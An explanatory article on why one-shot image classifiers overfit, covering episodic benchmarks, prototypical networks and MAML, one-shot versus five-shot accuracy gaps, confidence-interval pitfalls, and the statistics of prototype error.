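# Why few-shot image classifiers overfit when only one labelled example per class is available

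## What is a one-shot image classifier, and in what senses can it overfit?

A one-shot image classifier is a program that learns to recognise a class of object from a single labelled picture. It belongs to few-shot learning, the branch of machine learning for classes with only a handful of labelled examples. Deep neural networks usually need hundreds or thousands of examples per class, whereas a child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture in a book. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues used that comparison in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) to introduce a formulation of the problem that researchers still use.

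A one-shot classifier can label its few training pictures perfectly and still fail on many other pictures of the same things. This is an example of overfitting, which means that a model fits the examples it learned from much better than it handles new ones. In one-shot classification, the term refers to two different failures, and telling them apart takes some background on how the classifiers work.

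Five photographs cannot train a network with millions of weights, so nearly all one-shot methods first train on base classes, for which labelled images are plentiful. They then turn to novel classes, which were absent from that training. They carry over the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into a feature vector of some hundreds of numbers, called the image's embedding. A good backbone places images of the same class close together, and one-shot classification works to the extent that the backbone also does this for novel classes. Methods can skip the base classes, but they are then less accurate. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, tested this on eight datasets and found that prior training on base classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by 33.41 percentage points on average.

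### One episode, step by step

The standard test is the N-way K-shot task, with N classes and K labelled images of each. For a 5-way 1-shot task, a test program picks five novel classes at random, such as lion, vase, king crab, golden retriever and electric guitar. These come from miniImageNet, a benchmark that *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon, 2020) examines class by class. The program then draws one photograph from each class. These five photographs are called the support images, and in the standard setting they are the only information the classifier gets about the classes. The classes are identified only by number, so lion is class 1 and vase is class 2, and the numbering may change in the next task.

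The classifier is then tested on query images, which are other photographs of the same five classes, commonly 15 per class, or 75 in total. It must choose one of the five labels for each image. If 45 of the 75 choices are right, the score is 60%. Random guessing would score 1/N on average, which is 20% here. The support and query images together make up one episode.

The classifier in this example is inductive, meaning it labels each query image separately. A transductive classifier uses the whole batch of unlabelled query images together, so it has 80 images to work with but still only five labels.

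The result of a single episode depends a good deal on luck, so researchers average over many. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) used 600 episodes, a common choice, in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, and Galan-Cuenca and colleagues used 4,000. These averages are good for comparing methods but much less useful to someone who has one particular set of five photographs and wants to know how far to trust the result, as Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) complained in *Evaluating the Evaluators*.

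### Nearest prototypes and episodic training

The simplest family of methods compares the query image with the support images and picks the closest class. In the prototypical networks of Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, each class $k$ has a prototype $c_k$, the average embedding of its support images $S_k$:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f_\theta(x_i)$$

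Here $f_\theta$ is the backbone and $\theta$ its weights. With one shot there is nothing to average, and the prototype is the embedding of the one support image. The probability that a query image $x$ belongs to class $k$ falls with its squared distance from the prototype:

$$p(y=k\mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f_\theta(x)-c_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(-\lVert f_\theta(x)-c_{k'}\rVert^2)}$$

Suppose a new photograph of a lion lies at squared distance 1 from the lion prototype, 2 from the golden retriever, 3 from both the king crab and the vase, and 4 from the guitar. The formula gives lion 59%, golden retriever 22%, king crab and vase 8% each, and guitar 3%. Snell and colleagues also showed, by expanding the square, that the rule is equivalent to a linear classifier, so the border between two classes is flat and runs midway between their prototypes. With one shot, two photographs therefore determine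 the border between lion and golden retriever. How far such a prototype strays from the class centre, the average embedding of all images of the class, is a statistical question that needs separate treatment.

The Matching Networks of Vinyals and colleagues are a close relative. They predict a label $\hat y$ for the query image $\hat x$ as a weighted vote of the support labels $y_i$:

$$\hat y = \sum_i a(\hat x, x_i)\,y_i, \qquad a(\hat x,x_i) = \frac{e^{\,c(f(\hat x),\,g(x_i))}}{\sum_j e^{\,c(f(\hat x),\,g(x_j))}}$$

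The function $c$ is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, and $f$ and $g$ are embedding networks, which may be the same network. With five images per class, each support image contributes separately to the prediction in Matching Networks, while prototypical networks first average the embeddings in each class. With one image per class, the two rules are the same if they use the same backbone and distance measure.

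The same paper introduced episodic training, on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". The training program imitates the test, using base classes throughout. At each step it samples a few base classes, then a small support set $S$ and a batch $B$ of query images from those classes. It measures how well the network labels $B$ given $S$, and adjusts the weights to do better. Over many episodes this maximises

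$$\mathbb{E}_{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{S,B\sim L}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\log P_\theta(y\mid x,S)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the sampled set of classes. The labels must change places between episodes. If "saluki" were always class 3, the network could memorise that link and ignore the support set, and *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) accordingly describes the random reassignment of labels as a critical step. In practice few people match the conditions to the letter. Snell and colleagues kept the number of shots the same in training and testing, but for their 5-way 1-shot tests on miniImageNet they trained on 30 classes at a time, because harder episodes gave better accuracy.

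All the training episodes come from the same 64 base classes, even though the number of possible episodes is huge. There are 7,624,512 ways to choose five of these classes, and with 600 images per class, each choice allows about 78 trillion one-shot support sets.

### Adapting the weights, and training without episodes

A prototypical network leaves its weights alone when it receives the support images. MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, changes them. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, looked for starting weights from which one or a few steps of ordinary gradient descent would produce a good classifier for a new task. Training has an inner and an outer step. In the inner step, the network adapts to episode $i$ by lowering its loss on the support images:

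$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{support}}(f_\theta)$$

The outer step tests the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ on the query images and uses the outcome to improve the starting weights $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{query}}(f_{\theta_i'})$$

The step sizes are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Because $\theta_i'$ depends on $\theta$, the outer gradient passes through the inner step and requires second derivatives, though Finn and colleagues found that dropping them barely reduced accuracy on miniImageNet. On novel classes, only the inner step runs. The query labels are then hidden, so there is no way to check whether a step that helps on the five support images also helps on other images.

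The remaining family does without episodes. One trains an ordinary classifier on all the base classes at once, throws away its last layer, which is specific to those classes, and keeps the backbone. For each new task one then fits a fresh last layer to the support images. Bontonou and colleagues did this with logistic regression,

$$P = \operatorname{softmax}(FW)$$

where each row of $F$ is the embedding of one support image and $W$ has one column of weights per novel class. An embedding of 512 numbers and five classes make 2,560 weights, which five images have to determine. The version in *Scaling Laws for the Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-trained Image Classifiers* (2021) starts the new layer at random, freezes everything else, and takes five gradient steps on the five images.

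Fine-tuning can also reach further back into the network. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) gives the general form, which for one image in each of $N$ classes is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x_j,y_j)\in S}\ell(\hat f(x_j),y_j)$$

with $\hat f$ an adapted copy of the original model and $\ell$ the loss on one image.

These families can be combined. In *Meta-Baseline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a backbone on all base classes in the ordinary way, then classified images by nearest prototype, using cosine similarity and no further fitting. In another variant, they added episodic training between these two steps. Hu and colleagues started with a backbone trained on a large outside collection of images, trained it further on episodes from the base classes, and optionally fine-tuned it on the support images.

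### The benchmark datasets

Much of the evidence on one-shot accuracy comes from four photograph collections. Each sets some classes aside for validation, which means choosing between versions of a model before the final test on novel classes.

| Dataset | Contents | Base / validation / novel classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | Animals and objects from the ImageNet collection | 64 / 16 / 20 | 600 per class, 84 × 84 pixels |
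| tieredImageNet | A larger selection from ImageNet | 351 / 97 / 160 | Roughly 1,000 per class, 84 × 84 pixels |
| CIFAR-FS | Small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection | 64 / 16 / 20 | 600 per class, 32 × 32 pixels |
| CUB | Bird species | 100 / 50 / 50 | 11,788 in all |

Vinyals and colleagues created miniImageNet with 80 training and 20 test classes. A year later, Ravi and Larochelle introduced the now usual split of 64 training, 16 validation and 20 test classes. Their split uses a different set of 100 classes, so the earliest scores are not strictly comparable with later ones. In tieredImageNet, 608 classes are grouped into 34 super-categories, and no super-category supplies both base and novel classes, which makes the test classes less similar to the training classes. In CUB they are more similar, since all the classes are birds. The CUB split in the table comes from *Meta-Learning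 with Task-Adaptive Loss Function for Few-Shot Learning* (2021), which also describes a harder test that involves training on miniImageNet and testing on CUB.

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues object that such benchmarks flatter the methods. The base and novel classes are different classes, but they come from the same dataset and look alike; miniImageNet contains both house finches and robins, and both meerkats and ferrets. When they trained on other datasets instead, the average gain over no prior training fell from 33.41 to 23.75 points. Most of that difference comes from handwriting, historical symbols and musical notation, however. On miniImageNet it was 2.02 points and on CIFAR-FS 2.98, so for everyday photographs the objection has less force. (They shrank all images to 40 × 40 pixels, which may matter here.)

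### Overfitting to the support images

The textbook definition of overfitting compares two error rates. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, state it for few-shot learning. The empirical risk is the average loss on the $n$ support images, the population risk is the expected loss on a fresh image from the same classes, and the generalisation gap $G$ is the difference:

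$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i), \qquad L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big], \qquad G = L-\hat L$$

With thousands of training images, $\hat L$ is informative, because a model that does badly on its training data has not learned enough, and one that does far better there than elsewhere has overfitted. $\hat L$ is almost uninformative with one image per class. The lion prototype is the embedding of the lion support image, so the distance between them is zero and no other prototype can be nearer. Nearest-prototype classification therefore labels its support images correctly with any backbone, even one with random weights, unless two support images have the same embedding. A newly fitted last layer can almost always label them correctly too, because five points in a 512-dimensional space are almost always separable by flat boundaries. Bontonou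 and colleagues expect the training loss to approach zero.

If $\ell$ counts mistakes and $\hat L$ is zero, the gap $G$ equals $L$, the error rate on new images. A classifier that fits its support images perfectly but misclassifies other images of the same classes shows support overfitting, which only query images can reveal.

This is a broad use of the word. In machine learning, overfitting usually implies that the model has been fitted too closely to its training data and that stopping sooner would have been better. A prototypical network does no fitting to the support images but still has the gap, because one image may represent its class poorly. Under a stricter definition, a classifier overfits only if more fitting lowers query accuracy, which often happens. *Few and Fewer* (2024) reports fine-tuning on 5-way 1-shot support sets from eight datasets, with three training settings each.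 Accuracy fell in 22 of the 24 cases, by as much as 29 points, and the two small rises were within the margin of error. But fitting the support set perfectly does not always lower query accuracy. Vinyals and colleagues saw what they called "massive overfitting" when they fine-tuned on the support set, yet doing so raised their Matching Networks' accuracy on miniImageNet by a point or two.

Outside a benchmark there are no labelled query images, and the usual substitute is unavailable too. One cannot hold back part of the support set for checking, because a class that gives up its only image has none left to learn from. Theory offers bounds on the gap, and a small calculation with one that Kim and colleagues use shows how little five images can guarantee. With confidence $1-\delta$,

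$$L \le \hat L + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

Here $L$ and $\hat L$ are averages over a probability distribution $Q$ of models, and the KL term measures how far learning has moved $Q$ from its starting point $P$. In the best possible case, the models make no errors on the support images and $Q$ stays equal to $P$. For $n=5$ and 95% confidence, the bound on the error rate is then 0.76, compared with 0.80 for random guessing among five classes. (Five images with exactly one from each class are not quite the independent draws that the theorem assumes, but this hardly makes the bound more useful.) With 100 images the same calculation gives 0.20, and Kim and colleagues obtained their first useful guarantees at about that number of examples.

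### Overfitting to the base classes

The other failure happens earlier, before any novel class appears. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, define meta-overfitting as the case where what a system has learned from its training tasks does not generalise to the tasks it meets later. They call it relatively common, especially when training tasks are few. To measure it, one averages the query loss over whole episodes. For a set of classes $C$,

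$$R_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim C}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q_T}\big[\ell(h_{\theta,T}(x),y)\big]$$

where $T$ is an episode from those classes, $Q_T$ its query images, and $h_{\theta,T}$ the classifier that results from its support images. Meta-overfitting is a large value of $R_{\text{novel}}-R_{\text{base}}$.

The base-class episodes should use images that were not used in training. Otherwise the comparison mixes familiarity with the classes and familiarity with particular images. The latter can matter. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning as Supervised Learning* (2020), the gap between the training and test accuracy of prototypical networks widened when there were few base classes or few images in each. Chen and colleagues tested on unseen images of the base classes, and their model reached 86.42% accuracy on one-shot miniImageNet tasks from those classes and 63.33% on tasks from novel ones. They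 call the problem class-level overfitting, to distinguish it from sample-level overfitting. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) divides it further into memorization overfitting, where the network ignores the support set and relies on what it has memorised, and learner overfitting, where it uses the support set in a way that works only for the training tasks. Shuffling the labels between episodes helps only against memorization overfitting.

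A classifier can suffer from either failure without the other. In a simple 2-way 1-shot example, the backbone embeds each image as a single number, and the classifier puts the border halfway between the two support images. In every task, base or novel, half the images of one class land at 0 and half at 4, while half of the other class land at 6 and half at 10. Support images at 0 and 10, or at 4 and 6, put the border at 5, which classifies every query image correctly. Support images at 0 and 6 put it at 3, which misclassifies the images at 4. Support images at 4 and 10 put it at 7, which misclassifies the images at 6. Across these four equally likely pairs, query accuracy averages 87.5%, against 100% on the support images. The classifier therefore shows support overfitting, but no meta-overfitting, because base and novel classes behave alike.

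Now suppose another backbone maps all images of each base class to a single point, with a different point for each class. One-shot accuracy on base classes is then 100%. But nothing in its training required it to separate the novel classes, lions and golden retrievers, and it maps every image of both to 5. The classifier can only guess between them, so it scores 50% on its two support images and 50% on the queries. Accuracy is therefore the same on support and query images, but 50 points lower on novel classes than on base classes.

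The coincidence of embeddings in that case is artificial. Shift each image by a tiny random amount and support accuracy jumps to 100%, while query accuracy stays at 50%. On novel classes, in other words, meta-overfitting normally shows up as support overfitting as well. If the support images are all correct, the total shortfall splits into two parts, with $A$ for accuracy in per cent:

$$100-A_{\text{novel}} = (100-A_{\text{base}})+(A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{novel}})$$

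The model of Chen and colleagues has a one-shot shortfall of 36.67 points, of which 13.58 remain even on familiar classes and 23.09 come with novel ones. The split is approximate, since the 20 novel classes may be harder or easier to tell apart than the 64 base classes. The two parts are also not independent, because unfamiliar classes reduce this model's accuracy more when it has only one picture of each. With five support images per class, the parts shrink to 6.46 and 13.52 points.

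## How much accuracy is lost when each class has one example instead of five?

Chen and colleagues' model scored 16.69 points higher on novel classes with five support images per class than with one, which is about the usual difference. *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (Miao, Talavera and colleagues, 2026) lists the 5-way scores of 28 methods, and the median gap between one shot and five is about 16 points on miniImageNet and 15 on tieredImageNet.

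The table shows eight of these methods. ResNet-12 is a convolutional network with 12.4 million weights. ViT-S is a small vision transformer with 22 million weights, which cuts the image into patches. RFS fits a logistic regression to the embeddings from an ordinary pre-trained backbone, and FEAT adjusts the support embeddings to suit each task. CPEA and SMKD are transformer methods from 2023. DAFIC, Miao and colleagues' own method, also gives the network an estimate of the distance to each part of the scene.

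| Method | Backbone | miniImageNet 1-shot | miniImageNet 5-shot | Gap | tieredImageNet 1-shot | tieredImageNet 5-shot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | ResNet-12 | 49.24 | 58.05 | 8.81 | 67.92 | 72.41 | 4.49 |
| Matching Networks | ResNet-12 | 65.64 | 78.72 | 13.08 | 68.50 | 80.60 | 12.10 |
| Prototypical networks | ResNet-12 | 62.29 | 79.46 | 17.17 | 68.25 | 84.01 | 15.76 |
| RFS | ResNet-12 | 62.02 | 79.64 | 17.62 | 69.74 | 84.41 | 14.67 |
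| FEAT | ResNet-12 | 66.78 | 82.05 | 15.27 | 70.80 | 84.79 | 13.99 |
| CPEA | ViT-S | 71.97 | 87.06 | 15.09 | 76.93 | 90.12 | 13.19 |
| SMKD | ViT-S | 74.28 | 88.82 | 14.54 | 78.83 | 91.02 | 12.19 |
| DAFIC | ViT-S | 77.71 | 90.35 | 12.64 | 80.10 | 91.05 | 10.95 |

MAML has the smallest gap between one-shot and five-shot accuracy only because it improves so little with five images per class. On miniImageNet, its five-shot accuracy is lower than the one-shot accuracy of every other method in the table.

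Among the other methods, the gap tends to narrow as accuracy rises, from about 17 points to 13 on miniImageNet. But the newer methods have reduced five-shot mistakes by a larger proportion than one-shot mistakes. A prototypical network makes 1.8 times as many mistakes with one image per class as with five, and DAFIC makes 2.3 times as many. With DINOv2, a backbone pre-trained on a very large outside image collection, nearest-prototype classification scores 94.90% with one image and 98.59% with five, so it makes 3.6 times as many mistakes with one. This suggests that extra images fix some one-shot mistakes more readily than better features do.

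Tables like this need to be read with care. Miao and colleagues give the 2021 method PSST the same scores and margins of error on miniImageNet as they give RENet on CIFAR-FS, which looks like a copying error. For prototypical networks with ResNet-12, *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Malo, Falcão and Najman, 2026) quotes 59.25% with one shot and 75.60% with five from earlier work by Lee and colleagues, three to four points below the figures in the table. But the gap between one shot and five differs by less than a point, at 16.35 points in the quoted figures and 17.17 in the table.

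The gap between one-shot and five-shot accuracy depends on the number of shots in the training episodes. Malo and colleagues trained the original prototypical network on 20-way 1-shot episodes from CIFAR-FS. On 5-way tests, it scored 64.16% with one image per class and 78.39% with five, a gap of 14 points. The same model trained on 20-way 5-shot episodes scored 58.84% and 80.42%, a gap of 22 points. If each version is tested only with the number of shots it was trained on, the gap is 16 points.

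### Better methods gain fewer points when there are more images

In their main experiment, Malo and colleagues tested a new backbone for prototypical networks. It passes the image through seven parallel stacks of filters of different sizes and combines the results, so that it can pick up both fine and coarse patterns. They first reproduced the original network on miniImageNet, then swapped the backbone and kept the training procedure and random seed the same. One-shot accuracy rose from 48.28% to 52.81%, a gain of 4.53 points, and five-shot accuracy rose from 66.12% to 69.45%, a gain of 3.33 points.

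Miao and colleagues also saw mostly larger gains at one shot than at five when they added estimated depth to older methods as an extra input channel. On miniImageNet, prototypical networks gained 5.27 points at one shot and 4.65 at five, and RFS gained 8.01 and 5.58. DN4, which compares images patch by patch, was an exception, gaining 8.34 and 8.36. In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared large pre-trained backbones with up to ten images per class. On bird photographs, fine-tuned DINOv2 led the older DINO by 25.49 points with one image per class, 7.52 with five and 4.71 with ten.

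Better features raise accuracy less with five images per class than with one, largely because there are fewer mistakes left to remove. As a share of those mistakes, the improvement was slightly larger with five images. The new backbone of Malo and colleagues removed 9% of the mistakes with one image and 10% with five. Adding depth to RFS removed 21% with one image and 27% with five.

The benefit of fine-tuning grows more slowly as images are added. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues took networks pre-trained on other datasets and fine-tuned them on the support images of each task. On average, fine-tuning added 3.80 points with one image per class, 9.12 with five and 10.15 with ten. The benefit rose by 5.32 points from one image to five, but by only 1.03 from five to ten.

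### What the margin of error leaves out

Published scores usually come with a margin such as 48.28 ± 0.81. Researchers run $T$ random episodes, take the mean accuracy $\bar A$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_A$ of accuracy between episodes, and report a 95% confidence interval:

$$\bar A \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The margin applies to the mean over episodes, but it can be used to estimate the range in which a single episode is likely to fall. Malo and colleagues used 600 episodes, so a margin of 0.81 implies a standard deviation of $0.81\times\sqrt{600}/1.96$, or 10.1 points. Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues (2021) found in *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* that the difficulty of random episodes roughly follows a normal distribution. If accuracy does too, about 95% of one-shot episodes score between 28% and 68%. For the same network with five shots, the standard deviation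 is 8.0 points and the range is 50% to 82%.

Part of this spread comes from the random choice of query images, which, with the usual 75, accounts for a standard deviation of at most 5.8 points at one shot and 5.5 at five. Because variances add, the random choice of classes and support images must account for a standard deviation of at least 8.3 points at one shot and 5.8 at five. One-shot classification is therefore less predictable as well as less accurate. Shimabucoro and colleagues criticise averages over episodes, but they found that existing methods give enough information to help choose a classifier for a particular task.

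The interval is also too narrow for many of the conclusions drawn from it. The formula assumes independent episodes, but the test program draws them all from one limited set of images, which it reuses many times. As Lafargue and colleagues point out, the interval then shows how much the mean would vary across new episodes drawn from the same images. They call this a closed interval. Estimating how the method would do on new images of the same kind requires an open interval, which they obtained by never using an image twice.

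The comparison covered nine datasets with 5-way 5-shot tasks, using 600 episodes for the closed intervals, which allow images to be reused across episodes. In the results listed for individual methods, the open intervals, which don't allow reuse, are about four times as wide on average. The difference is greatest for small datasets. On a set of 840 texture photographs, a logistic regression on embeddings from CLIP, a backbone trained on captioned images, scored 79.59 ± 0.52 with reuse and 84.00 ± 4.50 without. Each episode takes 100 images, so 840 photographs supply at most eight episodes without reuse. On a collection of 7.7 million sketches, the closed interval was wider, at ± 0.66 compared with ± 0.36 for the open one, because the collection can supply far more than 600 separate episodes.

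miniImageNet was not among the nine, but a rough calculation is possible. Its 20 novel classes contain 12,000 images, and a 5-way 1-shot episode with 75 query images takes 80. Six hundred episodes therefore use each image four times on average. Without reuse there would be 150 episodes, and the margin of ± 0.81 would double to ± 1.62. Running 10,000 episodes would instead shrink it to ± 0.20, although nobody would have learned anything about images outside the original 12,000. Even the wider margin is somewhat optimistic, since the same 20 classes keep coming back.

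The ± margin on a reported accuracy does not cover differences between one laboratory's training run and another's. Snell and colleagues reported 68.20 ± 0.66% accuracy for five shots on miniImageNet, while the reproduction by Malo and colleagues gave 66.12 ± 0.64%. The intervals do not overlap, even though both groups trained the same kind of network for the same test.

The gap between one-shot and five-shot accuracy is about ten times the wider margin, so none of this casts doubt on the gap. The margins do matter when comparing methods. At one shot on miniImageNet, FewTURE, another transformer method in Miao and colleagues' list, scores 72.40 ± 0.78 and CPEA scores 71.97 ± 0.65, a difference too small relative to the margins to favour either method.

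A better way to compare two methods is to run both on the same episodes and average the differences. If $A$ and $B$ are their accuracies on an episode,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

Episodes that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, so the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods on traffic signs. If each method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference would have one of 8 points, compared with 14 on separate episodes. When images were not reused, pairing raised the number of conclusive comparisons from 57 to 94 out of 135. On traffic signs, the usual closed intervals had put fine-tuned DINO ahead of nearest-prototype classification with CLIP, but the paired test put DINO behind. They also found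 that, for one-shot tests without reuse, intervals were narrowest with one query image per class instead of the customary 15, because this leaves enough images for many more episodes.

### How much of the score comes from earlier training

A one-shot score also reflects what the network learned before it saw the support images. A study by Galan-Cuenca and colleagues gives an idea of how much this prior training contributes. They compare a network that learns from the support images alone with networks first trained on other classes of the same dataset (in-domain) or on a different dataset (out-of-domain).

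(The names can confuse. Setlur, Li and Smith, in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, call the standard benchmarks "out of distribution", because the training and test tasks use different classes. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call them in-domain because the pictures are of the same kind. Both descriptions are correct.)

The eight datasets were miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, four collections of written characters, one of musical notation and one of medical scans. The experiments tested Matching Networks, prototypical networks and Relation Networks, which learn their own measure of similarity between images. Tasks had 5 or 20 classes and 1, 5 or 10 images per class, and every experiment was repeated with five random seeds. The average gains of 33.41 points in-domain and 23.75 out-of-domain combine results from all these settings, so they are not one-shot figures.

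The in-domain advantage of 9.66 points also depends on how the results are averaged. Out-of-domain pre-training gained 23.64 points on 5-way tasks and 10 on 20-way tasks, where it made the networks worse on the two photograph datasets. The overall gain should lie between these two figures, and averaging over every pair of datasets does give a lower figure, 20.35.

On miniImageNet, the standard benchmark, pre-training raised accuracy by only 9.97 points in-domain and 7.95 out-of-domain, so the small in-domain advantage of 2.02 points is less reassuring than it looks. The proportional difference is less striking, because out-of-domain pre-training delivered 80% of the in-domain gain on miniImageNet, compared with 71% over all eight datasets. Reducing the images to 40 × 40 pixels may have limited both gains, since it discards more than three quarters of a miniImageNet image's pixels and could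 easily remove details that distinguish a house finch from a robin.

The clearest one-shot figures are for Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. With five classes and one example of each (5-way 1-shot), accuracy was 62.3% after in-domain pre-training and averaged 43.4% after pre-training on each of seven other datasets. The worst of the seven was 27 points below the in-domain result. With 20 classes and five examples of each (20-way 5-shot), the gap was smaller, at 61.7% against 53.8%, and the best outside dataset reached 72.6%, higher than the in-domain result. Prior training on similar images seems to matter more when there is only one example per class, although the two settings also differ in the number of classes.

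However, these networks were weak by current standards. Malo and colleagues reached 97.53% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks with a prototypical network and their new backbone. Omniglot is nearly solved, so a score of 62.3% suggests that something in the shared set-up, perhaps the short training of 4,000 episodes, limited the networks' accuracy. The direction of the results is credible, but the size of the effects may not carry over to well-trained models.

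Miao and colleagues trained a transformer on the base classes of miniImageNet with episodes alone, and it scored 30.49% at one shot and 41.23% at five. When they first pre-trained it on the same images without labels, it scored 69.12% and 84.88%. Pre-training added 38.63 points at one shot, much more than the four extra support images per class added for either network. The extra images added 15.76 points with pre-training and 10.74 without it, so a small gap between one shot and five can be a sign of poor features.

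A one-shot score on miniImageNet therefore measures both how well a single image defines a class and how well the base classes prepared the network for that image. It does not predict the accuracy of a network trained on only five photographs, one per class. It also does not apply directly to medical scans classified by a network trained only on animals and furniture.

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found that the labels in the outside dataset were almost unnecessary. When they treated each unlabelled picture as its own class and used altered copies of it as support images, they gained 27.71 points after fine-tuning, compared with 27.97 with the real labels. The choice of dataset mattered much more, with the best source beating the worst by 11.2 points on average. They also devised a score that predicts the best source from measures of similarity between datasets, and the sources selected this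 way were a median of 1.37 points below the best available. But they tuned the score on results from the same eight datasets, so it may work less well on a new one.

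## Why does one example misplace the centre of its class?

The embedding of a photograph is its class centre plus a deviation, which reflects whatever sets that photograph apart from others of its class, such as pose, light and background. When a classifier averages the embeddings of several support images to form a prototype, their deviations partly cancel. With only one image, the prototype keeps the whole deviation.

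A short calculation gives the size of the error. Let $\mu$ be the centre of a class, and let $z_1,\dots,z_K$ be the embeddings of $K$ independent random images from it. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how the coordinates of the embeddings vary within the class. Its trace, $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, which equals the average squared distance from an image to its class centre. This is the within-class variance. The prototype $c$ is the average of the $z_i$, and its expected squared error is

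$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c-\mu\rVert^2=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[(z_i-\mu)\cdot(z_j-\mu)\big]=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma}{K}$$

The double sum has $K^2$ terms. Those that pair two different images average zero, because the images' deviations are independent. That leaves $K$ terms, each averaging $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma$.

The squared error is therefore largest at $K=1$, where it equals the full within-class variance. A second image halves it, and all later images together can remove at most the other half. With five images the error falls to a fifth of its original value, and with ten to a tenth. Accuracy follows a similar curve. Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, trained a prototypical network on one-shot episodes from miniImageNet and tested it with different numbers of support images. It scored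 48.89% with one image per class, 56.54% with two, 64.70% with five and 68.90% with ten. The second image added 7.65 points, and the next eight added 12.36 in total.

The formula assumes independent images, and five pictures of the same lion on the same afternoon are not independent. If the deviations of any two support images have a correlation of $\rho$, the squared error becomes $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma\,(1+(K-1)\rho)/K$. With a correlation of 0.5, five images reduce the error to 60% of its one-shot value, compared with 20% for independent images.

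### Why a "biased" prototype is an unbiased estimate

Papers on few-shot learning often call a prototype "biased" when it lies away from the class centre because it is computed from few images. In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average over many random draws differs from the true value. The average of $K$ random embeddings has expected value $\mu$ for any $K$, including 1, so the prototype is an unbiased estimate of the class centre. But it has high variance, so each draw misses the centre, even though the errors point in different directions and average to zero over many draws.

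More images reduce variance but not bias. Subtracting a fixed correction can remove a known bias, but it cannot fix a one-shot prototype, because the error changes with the support image. Methods that correct prototypes therefore have to draw on other information, such as the base classes or the unlabelled query images.

A prototype can also be statistically biased if someone chooses the support image instead of drawing it at random. Product photographs on white backgrounds would bias it this way, and using five of them instead of one would not reduce the bias.

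### A worked example with two classes

The effect of a misplaced prototype depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose that embeddings have 100 coordinates, that within each class these are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that two class centres are 5 apart. The total within-class variance is 100, so a one-shot prototype typically lies about 10 from its class centre, twice the distance between the two centres. The classifier still chooses correctly between the two classes about three times in four.

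To see why, take a query image from class $a$, with embedding $\mu_a+q$. The prototypes are $\mu_a+u$ and $\mu_b+v$, where $u$ and $v$ are their errors, and $d=\mu_a-\mu_b$ is the line between the centres. The classifier compares two squared distances, and it is right when the difference $\alpha$ is positive:

$$\alpha=\lVert d+q-v\rVert^2-\lVert q-u\rVert^2=\lVert d\rVert^2+2d\cdot q-2d\cdot v+2q\cdot(u-v)+\lVert v\rVert^2-\lVert u\rVert^2$$

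On average the two prototype errors are equally long and everything else with a random factor vanishes, so the mean of $\alpha$ is $\lVert d\rVert^2=25$. With one shot, a query lies at an average squared distance of 200 from its own prototype and 225 from the other. The variances of the random terms add up to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)=4\cdot25\left(1+\frac1K\right)+\frac{800}{K}+\frac{400}{K^2}$$

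Since $\alpha$ is a sum over 100 coordinates, it is roughly normal. Accuracy is then about $\Phi(25/\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Contribution to the variance of $\alpha$ | One image | Five images | Known centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query's deviation along the line between the centres | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong prototype's error along that line | 100 | 20 | 0 |
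| Query's deviation combined with the prototype errors | 800 | 160 | 0 |
| Difference in length between the prototype errors | 400 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 1,400 | 296 | 100 |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 0.67 | 1.45 | 2.50 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 93% | 99% |

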